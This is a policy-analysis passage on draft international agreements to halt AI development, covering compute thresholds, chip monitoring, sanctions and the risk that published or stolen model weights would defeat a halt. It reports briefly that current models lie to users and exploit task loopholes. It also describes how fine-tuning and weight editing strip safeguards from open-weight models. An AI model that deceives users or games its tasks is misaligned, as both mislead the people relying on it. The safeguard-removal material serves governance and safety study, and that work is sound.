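However, the argument for a long halt would be much weaker. The off switch would still be useful as insurance, but most of the remaining danger under Light-Touch would come from misuse, which governments could reduce by keeping the most dangerous models closed while development continued. A halt would also postpone any medical and economic gains from advanced AI. The authors list this delay as a drawback, but no column measures it, and it would matter far more once extinction was no longer the likely alternative.

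Easy alignment would also undermine the assumption that nobody can win a race to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher consider a Chinese victory about as bad as an American one, because either country would probably build a system it could not control. If the winner could control its system, it would matter a great deal who won, and a government might accept a high risk of war to avoid coming second.

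Amodei's position comes close to this. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great. He also said he believes companies can build it safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Eli Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. If they need many years, he argues, the American lead over China is much too short, and the two countries have to make a deal.

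Lifland would accept either the agreement that MIRI's team drafted in November 2025 or *AI 2040*, the plan from his own group, the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Barnett and Scher's table has no row for this plan, which most resembles the slow, supervised progress they mention as one way Light-Touch could end.

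The ranking depends more on the assumption that a halt is feasible than on how difficult alignment is. If governments cannot agree on a halt or enforce one, the option in the table's top row is unavailable, however good its ratings. When their draft agreement appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Lifland proposes that the United States pause its own AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing the race.

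## What do the 2025 book and the two draft agreements ask governments to do?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to halt AI development. The book's online supplements include *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In a footnote in the supplements, they advise against building an off switch first, because they think the situation is already out of hand and doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late. They refer governments that still prefer that smaller step to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which published its own draft agreement two months after the book. That draft also calls for a full halt.

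### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. Nobody can read the resulting weights well enough to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Training still makes models better at pursuing goals, which may not be the goals their makers had in mind. A superintelligence might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. People would lose a fight against it and have no chance to learn from the failure and try again. They conclude that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

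Scher and colleagues, who wrote the November agreement, give a shorter version of this case and some evidence for its early steps. Developers try to stop their models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks, but the models still do both. This is good evidence that developers cannot reliably choose how a model behaves, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want something incompatible with human survival, since nobody has built one.

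The case for the agreement doesn't depend on the book's near-certainty that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, which is roughly what many experts expect, would justify a halt. Regulators of nuclear power and other industries already guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But in the preamble, which is nearly identical in the two drafts, governments would declare themselves alarmed by the prospect that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". A government that accepted only the 10% argument might want different wording.

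### What the book demands

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the practical side in another supplement, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* They say they are not experts in international law and call their ideas first drafts. They want to stop nearly all AI research and development for decades, because nobody knows how far AI can advance before it becomes dangerous. AI improves through better chips, more use of chips and better algorithms, and they want controls on all three.

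Chips look like the easiest of these to control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. Governments could therefore stop the production of AI chips and watch a small number of suppliers for signs that someone is secretly building a replacement supply chain. Existing chips could keep running existing AIs if inspectors monitored the chips. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that a ban does not need to take away modern chatbots.

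They also think governments could find the large data centres. In mid-2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips, each using about as much electricity as an average American home. To show how hard it would be to hide such a site, they consider the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a US military bunker whose diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips. A long training run on those chips would need roughly one tanker of fuel a day. A hidden site with 200,000 chips would need 20 tankers a day, which somebody would notice.

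Yudkowsky and Soares propose limiting individuals to "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s, the standard AI chip of 2024. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few people. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they accept that the limit would hold up some interesting projects. They would rather set it too low than too high, because they think setting it too high could kill everyone. The draft treaty allows 16, and a footnote explains that the book's figure was meant to be clearly safe and that 16 is probably still safe for some time. Neither number comes from an estimate of where the danger starts, and the treaty's drafters describe their figures as guesses.

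Yudkowsky and Soares also make a harsher demand, that governments make it illegal to publish new AI algorithms. They explain in *Why a research ban?* that a single paper in 2017 made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial chips. If another discovery let people train powerful AI on home computers, governments would need far more intrusive controls, which would also fail sooner. They expect a ban to deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. They give no evidence for the 99.9%, but a less effective ban would still slow research by cutting off most of the money and ending the open exchange of results that the field relies on.

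The supplements on a shutdown, the research ban and chip ownership contain no rule for open-weight models, though two remarks come close. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that AIs able to automate AI research "could be easily copied and distributed" and might not need much hardware to run. They also point out that, even if nobody built new language models, people could study the existing ones and find ideas for more efficient algorithms. Both worries would apply most strongly to published weights, which anyone can copy and examine, but they do not say so. They do want to stop the publication of research on methods.

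### The rules in both drafts

The November agreement has the same 15-article structure as the book's treaty and repeats much of its wording. The central rule, in Article IV, bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and accept oversight. Smaller runs need no permission. Post-training has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP.

The ban would cover models that were ordinary in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the state of the art that August, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The ban would also cover the invented chatbot with 70 billion weights, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Like MIRI in its letter to NTIA, Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, and they use the number of training operations only as a substitute.

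The ceiling is low partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year, which is close to the rate MIRI gave NTIA in 2024. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP done one year later would produce a model about as capable as DeepSeek-V3, and one done two years later would produce a model that would originally have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In both drafts, the head of the international agency can tighten the thresholds immediately if there is a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it.

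Article V requires governments to have any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (a "covered chip cluster") moved to, or registered at, a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's May 2026 summary of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At realistic but optimistic speeds, a cluster of 16 H100s, which falls just within the limit, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which a run must be reported, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold at which it is banned.

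Under Article V, governments have 120 days to find and consolidate all their covered clusters. Scher and colleagues do not seem to expect them to finish on time. Their appendix schedules registration of clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents for the first day, above 1,000 for the tenth and above 100 for the hundredth. The smallest covered clusters, between 16 and 100, take until the second year. Most of the world's AI chips are in large data centres, so this delay would leave out only a small share of total computing power, but it would still put many governments in breach for more than a year.

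Under Article VI, inspectors also track each new AI chip from the factory to its installation at a declared site, and a factory they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. Members can normally buy chips from each other, but sales to countries outside the agreement are normally refused, which gives countries that want AI chips a reason to join.

Under Article VII, inspectors check what the chips at declared sites are doing. They can use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They can also restrict the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could answer users' questions but not train a large model. If the inspectors cannot be confident about a site, its chips must be switched off.

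Articles VIII and IX divide sensitive research into two classes. Scientists may carry out "controlled" research if their government monitors it and lets the agency review it. Nobody may carry out "banned" research, and governments must not fund, host, teach or publish it. Each government would set up a domestic agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. International officials could interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to follow many of them. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

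Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Each country would have to accept up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year, in which it must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours.

### Sanctions and force

A government that suspects another of cheating starts with a formal question under Article XI. The other government has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain. If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, demand that the violating government give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

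Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any force must be necessary and proportionate. The member may not annex territory or try to change a government, and it must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The council reviews the action only after it has been taken.

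Article II gives this power a wide reach by presuming that any AI development that breaks the limits in Article IV without the agency's authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. A government planning a strike would therefore have to prove only that a secret project had broken the limits, not what the project was for. This avoids a dispute about intentions that nobody could settle in time. However, a company that trained an ordinary chatbot with slightly too much computation would also be legally presumed to be building superintelligence, and its main protection would be the requirement that force be proportionate.

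Article XII also applies to countries that never joined and to countries that leave. A member can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit that similar pressure failed with North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. As precedents for force, they cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

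### Where the drafts differ

The main differences concern who decides.

| | Book's draft treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval, but the agency can extend the period | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
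| Training techniques | No list of permitted techniques | Only techniques on the agency's list, for runs above 10²² FLOP |
| Information on declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The agency shares it with the United States and China |
| Restricted research | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, and any approach to AI beyond machine learning | Research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification |
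| Challenge inspections | A majority of the council can order one | The whole council must agree |
| Chip production | Tracked | Tracked, and the council may cap yearly output |
| Amendments | Any state may propose one, and any state can block it | The council decides by consensus |

The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency that resembles existing UN bodies, with an assembly in which every member has one vote. The November agreement gives the daily work to a Coalition Technical Body, whose actions either the United States or China can veto. Scher and colleagues defend the vetoes as reflecting where power lies. They think an American pause alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. The two governments therefore have to agree before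 anything else can work. A small council can also change the rules quickly.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a challenge inspection needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. Under the book's treaty, eight members of a full council could order an inspection of either country. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two countries' intelligence services, which would run their own checks and receive everything the Coalition Technical Body learns. This may be more realistic, since neither country is likely to let eight other governments send inspectors to its military sites. But it makes the agreement depend heavily on espionage to check the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

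The two drafts also differ on approval. Under the book's treaty, an application is approved if the agency does not act within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes and the applicant can appeal. The November agreement sets no deadline and requires both sets of inspectors to sign before anything starts. American or Chinese officials could therefore stop a medium-sized training run in any member country, including each other's.

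The November agreement is more lenient on research. As worded, the book's treaty would restrict all research on new approaches to AI, and even work that only made AI cheaper to use. Scher and colleagues would restrict improvements in training only if they "significantly" raised a model's abilities or "dramatically" reduced the computation it needs, and they encourage work on particular applications such as drug discovery. The Coalition Technical Body would have to decide what counts as significant. Under the November agreement, inspectors could monitor scientists' employment but not their whereabouts, while the book's treaty would let them monitor both.

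### How governments might get there

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. In Appendix C they sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The declaration would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Both countries would begin to track chips at home and study verification methods.

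The two governments then set up secure lines between senior officials, warn each other before major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems. The reports cover what each system can do and where its hardware is, but not its weights or algorithms. In the third stage, the two governments negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking them, while other countries start to make commitments. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world works on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. In the last stage, it builds superintelligence safely.

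The early stages ask little of governments, which could begin them without believing that superintelligence would kill anyone. The hard step is from the second stage to the third, when the two governments go from exchanging information to giving up capabilities. Appendix C gives no dates and doesn't explain what would persuade them to take that step. MIRI's May 2026 summary suggests that a frightening near miss, a surge of public support or better understanding among policymakers could persuade them. It also observes that political will for a policy is often absent until it suddenly appears, which is true of some policies but is no reason to expect it for this one.

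Scher and colleagues define the end of the halt a little better than the team's research agenda does. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI further. The agreement's articles include none of these conditions. The agreement has no end date, and in practice the United States and China would decide together when to loosen it.

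The version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 changes little. It contains only the main text and refers readers to the longer paper for the articles. The one substantial addition is a reference to a public statement from late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Scher and colleagues now present their agreement as an example of what such a prohibition could look like. They keep the thresholds from November 2025, although by their own estimate of algorithmic progress, developers could do roughly twice as much with 10²⁴ FLOP by July 2026.

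### One training run under the November rules

Suppose France has joined the agreement and a French company wants to train a new general-purpose model with 8 billion weights on 2 trillion word fragments. At six operations per weight for each fragment, the training run takes 6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion, or about 10²³ FLOP. That is ten times the threshold for monitoring and a tenth of the ceiling. The company owns 128 H100s, which could finish the run in about nine days.

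The chips are a covered cluster, so the company can now keep them in its own building only if that building is a declared site. Because the cluster is small, the authorities will probably have moved it to a larger monitored data centre. The company still owns the chips and uses them remotely.

Before the training run starts, France reports it to the Coalition Technical Body, along with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation. The body's staff can examine the data under supervision, with a log of what they looked at and safeguards against copying. If they do not get enough access, they can refuse to approve the run. They also agree in advance on small changes the company may make during the run.

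American and Chinese inspectors then come to the data centre and check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list. Either country's inspectors can demand changes or refuse to sign. If the company's engineers have found a way for the model to learn more from less data, the inspectors will not approve the method. The discovery may also count as restricted research, which the company would have to report to the French authorities through a secure channel.

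Training begins once both have signed. During the run, the Coalition Technical Body may ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. The company's model is finished after nine days. The body may ask for a copy of it to test, and can use the results to decide whether 10²³ FLOP is now enough to produce a dangerous model.

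The company might try to avoid all this by using 16 unmonitored chips, in which case the run would take about 73 days. This would be illegal, but it would not require a hidden data centre or unusual amounts of electricity, and the authorities would probably learn of it only from chip sales records or an informant. The rules are therefore much better at stopping runs near the ceiling than runs of this size. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think models at the bottom of the monitored range are harmless with 2025 algorithms. The French model would be ten times larger than those models, and better algorithms would make it more capable still.

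### The release of weights

May the French company now publish its model? None of the 15 articles in either draft regulates the release of weights directly.

Article XIII, on evaluations and reviews, would be the natural place for a rule on releasing weights, but it does not require a model to pass a test before its owner releases it. It lets the agency test models from declared runs to inform the thresholds for training, chips and research. The article also bars member governments from accessing a model they did not train unless the owner agrees. This protects the owner's secrets but does not stop the owner from publishing the weights.

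Other articles might restrict some releases indirectly. Article I forbids the deployment of superintelligence, which would presumably include publishing its weights. Article VIII forbids governments to share or publish banned research, and governments might argue that this covers a model made with a banned technique. The inspectors who approve a run can demand changes to it, and they might try to require a promise not to publish the weights before they sign off. These are all inferences that Scher and colleagues do not discuss.

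They do mention open weights elsewhere. In the notes to Article IV, they accept that people will go on using models whose weights are already public. In a list of steps governments could take immediately, they propose that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and for testing, to reduce the risk from biological and other weapons of mass destruction. They also want a US agency to assess what open-source models mean for national security. Neither step is part of the agreement, and MIRI's May 2026 summary does not mention open weights.

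Scher and colleagues do not explain the omission, which is surprising because the same team wrote in July 2025 that most plans for a halt would need restrictions on open release. The most likely reason is the low limit on training compute. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below it not to be dangerous, so a new model trained within the limit should, on their assumptions, be safe to publish. This reasoning does not cover the exceptions that the Coalition Technical Body can grant for larger training runs, such as those for medical technology.

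It also does not cover powerful models that companies trained before the agreement and kept private. Scher and colleagues designed their rules in 2025, when models were considerably weaker, and judged that no existing model could do catastrophic harm simply by running. The articles would stop a company from training a successor to its best private model, but not from posting the existing model's weights online.

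## Why would releasing more capable weights make a halt unenforceable?

Under either draft, a company could probably post its best private model online without breaking any rule, but doing so could make the draft's rules much harder to enforce. How much harder depends on what the model can do. Barnett and Scher ask in their research agenda, "What level of AI proliferation would render an Off Switch infeasible?" They suggest ways to find this level but do not say what it is.

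### The argument, step by step

The reasons for expecting such a limit are scattered across the agenda and the November agreement. Put together, they make an argument with six premises:

1. Governments can enforce a halt as long as dangerous AI work needs large clusters of chips, because inspectors can find and watch large clusters.
2. Training a highly capable model takes a large cluster, but running or modifying a finished model does not.
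3. Publishing the weights gives the finished model to anyone who wants it, and nobody can recall the copies.
4. Some models would be dangerous to run, either because they could help someone cause a catastrophe or because they could speed up research toward superintelligence.
5. Once the weights of such a model are public, governments have to control what people do with it on small private machines as well as in data centres.
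6. Governments cannot do that, or could do it only through surveillance that nobody should accept.

If all six claims are true, publishing such a model would make a halt unenforceable. The argument does not apply to a model that is harmless to run and would stay harmless after modification.

The case for monitoring chips depends on large clusters being easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. That is more than 90,000 times the 16 H100s that the agreement would leave unmonitored.

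Running a model takes far less computation than training it. Training the invented chatbot with 70 billion weights took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s more than 12 years. Running it takes about 140 billion operations per word fragment. Even at a tenth of their training speed, the same 16 chips would produce about 11,000 fragments a second, enough for more than 200 copies of the chatbot, each writing 50 fragments a second. The light post-training in that example would take them about seven hours.

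A limit on training therefore stops people with small clusters from making such a model, but not from using or altering one that somebody else has published. Barnett and Scher point out that if fine-tuning alone could make a model dangerous, governments would have to worry about very small amounts of computing. They would also get little warning, because a short post-training run is much harder to notice than a large training run. MIRI told NTIA in 2024 that nobody can reverse a release, and NTIA agreed.

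The November agreement also relies on research bans, informants and ordinary law, so it is a little too strong to say that enforcement depends on large clusters. These measures would still deter most people from misusing a published model, but not a determined few. How serious that problem is depends on what the model lets them do.

### How capable is too capable?

Barnett and Scher give three example tests for deciding that a model must not spread: whether it speeds up AI research and development fivefold, whether it reaches "Critical" (the highest level of danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework), and whether the world could still implement an off switch if the model were open-sourced and spread widely. The third is exactly what a government would need to know, but it restates the problem, and evaluators could not run it without first working out which abilities would defeat an off switch.

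The fivefold test is the most informative of the three because it is unrelated to weapons. It reflects Barnett and Scher's concern that as models useful for AI research spread, more groups would have to stop. Scher and colleagues add that a model able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms, which would offset restrictions on hardware.

A rough calculation shows why five years' progress in one might be too much. Suppose better algorithms normally cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If a published model let researchers make five years' progress in one, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in that year. A result that had taken 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the agreement allows, would then take about 4 × 10²¹, less than half the reporting threshold for governments.

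This calculation assumes that research continues at full strength, but a halt would ban most of it, and the speed-up would apply only to the research that remained. If a ban cut progress to a fiftieth of its former pace, a fivefold speed-up would bring it back to a tenth. A model that passed the test when research was unrestricted might therefore do much less damage during a well-enforced halt. It would do the most damage if people published it before the halt, while thousands of researchers could still use it legally.

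It also matters whether AI research needs large experiments, which Barnett and Scher list as an open question. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some evidence that it does. The paper measured how much better designs improved on the LSTM, an older type of network that the transformer replaced in language models. For small models, comparable to transformers trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested cut the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper estimated by extrapolation that switching to the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 352. Someone with a very small machine would have seen little of the transformer's advantage, and might do no better at recognising the next such discovery, even with an AI's help. But 16 H100s are not a very small machine in this sense, since they can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week.

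The right test may also depend on who would get the model. Barnett and Scher give the example of an AI that can help with biological weapons as much as someone with a PhD in the subject. It could make a terrorist group far more dangerous but add little to what a state can already do. A model that speeds up AI research would be useful to both, so it would be a danger even if a government's rivals already had good scientists.

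### Why use is harder to watch than training

If a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it. Scher and colleagues consider it "much easier" to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence.

MIRI does not explain at length why inference is harder to monitor than training, but the reason is fairly clear. Training a large model requires many chips with fast connections between them, and inspectors can check for both. Dangerous and harmless inference look alike from outside, because a model designing a better training algorithm uses the same chips, cables and electricity as one helping with tax returns. To tell them apart, a person or another AI has to examine the questions and answers.

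AI companies already monitor some inference on their own machines, for example to catch users who want help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues do not know how complete this monitoring is, or whether it would get less reliable as models improved. Research toward superintelligence may be harder to recognise than a request for help with a weapon, because much of it is ordinary programming and mathematics.

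These difficulties grow sharply once the weights are public. Governments can at least require the operators of a dangerous model to check every request or switch it off if it runs only in a few large data centres, but public weights let people do the same work on private computers with no operator checking it. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". The second claim is a value judgment that some governments would not share. A state that already watches its citizens' computers closely might accept inference monitoring in exchange for using powerful models, but the halt has to work everywhere, including in countries that would refuse monitoring.

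Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains such a model. Their agreement is meant to take effect before any system can automate AI research, so that controls on training and research are enough. As of August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that just running existing models could advance superintelligence much. That may no longer hold. *TamperBench*, which concerns misuse, reported in February 2026 that leading developers of closed models had warned that their systems might be crossing critical thresholds, and that open-weight models were only several months behind. If both points are right, some open-weight models would have reached similar levels by the end of 2026, unless their developers held them back.

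Barnett and Scher write that if governments act too late, countries might have to delete AIs that can automate research and go back to weaker ones. Otherwise, a violator could use the stronger AIs to make dangerous progress quickly on limited hardware. They expect the deletion to be difficult to verify. This would be true even for a model held by one company, and for a published model there would be no complete list of copies to check.

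The argument assumes that people could run a dangerous model on small private machines, so it is weaker for a model that needs a lot of computing to do anything dangerous. Many recent models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer. If a published model could do dangerous research only with thousands of chips running for weeks, its users would need a large data centre, at least at first, and inspectors could find it.

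Work that now needs a large cluster might before long fit on a small one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling about five- to tenfold a year. That figure includes the effects of cheaper chips, commercial pressure and a switch to newer models, so it overstates how quickly one fixed set of weights becomes cheaper to run. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, their estimate for better algorithms alone is about threefold a year. At that rate, work that needs 1,600 H100s would fit on 16 after a little over four years. Better prompting can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights, and Scher and colleagues would have the Coalition Technical Body monitor older models for such gains.

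### What better algorithms do to the thresholds

Even if nobody published another model, better algorithms would gradually make dangerous training possible on small clusters. In the 2025 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the same training takes only about 1,000 after two years and fewer than 16 after six. By the estimates in the November agreement, governments could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s but might miss one of 1,000.

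The agreement's thresholds weaken in the same way. A result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement begins would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, three years later. That is still nearly four times the reporting threshold, so a secret run would be illegal. But 16 H100s could finish it in about 27 days, and nobody monitors a cluster of that size. After a little over four years, the same result would take less than 10²² FLOP, and anyone with 16 H100s could legally do the training in a week without reporting it.

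The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the large first stage of training. Other estimates based on older data or similar methods agree with it fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

Studies that include more recent models tend to find a faster fall in the computation needed for a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. Its central estimate is that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of several times a year, possibly ten times or more.

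The highest estimate comes from MIRI's governance team, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which appeared a month after the agreement. For each of several levels of ability, its author found the models that had reached that level with less computation than any before them, and measured how fast the required computation fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction across the levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment was about 60-fold. After also considering earlier studies, the author expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

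This estimate measures how quickly developers catch up with abilities that somebody has already reached, which is what matters for a halt that tries to stop others from rebuilding existing models. It also counts post-training, which the older study left out. But developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks without making them equally good at other things, which would inflate the estimate. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's estimate thought it was too high, but agreed that threefold is too low.

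Because the estimates differ so much, it is worth seeing what each would mean for a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP at the start:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the figure | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until it falls below 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report* | 1.3 × 10²³ | 91 days | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.2 |
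| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days | 2.6 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, forecast for one year | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2 hours | 1.5 |

The last row is the least reliable because it extends a one-year forecast to three years. Even in the sixfold row, the training limit would lose most of its effect in under three years, which would seriously weaken the agreement.

All four rows assume that research on algorithms continues as before, but the agreement bans such research, largely because of this problem. The Coalition Technical Body could also lower the thresholds. Barnett and Scher suggest that progress outside the law might slow down by itself during a halt, since new ideas may become harder to find and people working in secret would have few resources. The table therefore better describes what would happen if a halt were delayed, or if the research ban failed, than what would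 happen under the agreement.

A partial ban might still fail suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress in a single step. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the same change. If most progress comes from a few discoveries, inspectors could see little progress for several years and then find that their thresholds were much too high.

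Cheaper hardware adds a smaller problem. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued, 16 H100s' worth of chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $150,000 three years later, and many more people could afford to reach the limit. The agreement tries to prevent this too, by restricting research on better AI chips.

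Publishing weights has a much faster effect than any of these trends. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, it would take more than eight years for a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train to come within reach of a week's training on 16 H100s. If the developer publishes the weights, people with 16 H100s can have the model the same day. They can also train smaller models on its answers, and no operator can limit how many answers they collect.

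### Stolen weights

Most of this argument applies equally to theft, because a thief can run and modify the model as freely as someone who downloads published weights. Barnett and Scher write that theft would greatly increase the risks of proliferation and complicate international coordination, and that AI developers fall far short of the security needed to stop a determined state.

Publishing a model's weights differs from theft mainly in how many people end up with the model. A government that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it secret. It would become one more party that had to agree to a halt, which is a serious problem but a familiar kind for diplomats, and it probably also has large data centres that other countries can watch. A published model goes to thousands of people at once, and no negotiation can include them all. Theft has the same effect only if the thief, or someone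 who steals from the thief, posts the weights online.

Publication and theft also need different remedies. A government can ban publication, and most companies would obey. Banning theft achieves little, so developers have to secure their computers, buildings and staff. If things go on as they are, Barnett and Scher do not expect companies to manage this in time, and they expect foreign governments to steal advanced systems.

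A ban on publishing weights would therefore not be enough to protect a halt. Any dangerous model that exists could leak, and a halt would have to last for decades. This gives Scher and colleagues another reason to prevent such models from being trained. The risk of leaks also weakens the case for treating release as the decisive step. Keeping weights closed mainly delays their spread if thieves are likely to take a model within a year and pass it on, but it still prevents most of the spread if the likely thief is a state that would guard its copy.

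### Could a powerful model be safe to publish?

The argument would also fail if developers could publish a capable model that nobody could use for dangerous work. The weights would still spread and nobody could recall them, but governments would not need to monitor how people used them. Barnett and Scher include this possibility among their research questions, and in 2024 MIRI called one version of it promising.

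The most encouraging results come from leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model, instead of training the model to refuse to share it. Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge is still in the weights. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about dangerous subjects from the training data, then tried to teach the models that knowledge by fine-tuning. The models appeared to withstand more fine-tuning than researchers had tried against any earlier safeguard of this kind.

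The new safeguards are progress, but attacking them is cheap. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a model may resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, yet an attacker might complete that many in minutes for tens of dollars. A serious attacker could spend far more and combine fine-tuning with other methods, such as editing the weights directly or removing parts of the network. Researchers have not yet tested the safeguards against this full range of attacks.

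It is also hard to tell which safeguards work best, because researchers have used different attacks and measured success in different ways. *TamperBench* tries to fix this with a common set of tests, and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that developers' technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no results from tampering tests. It identified only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to make the model dangerous by fine-tuning it before publication.

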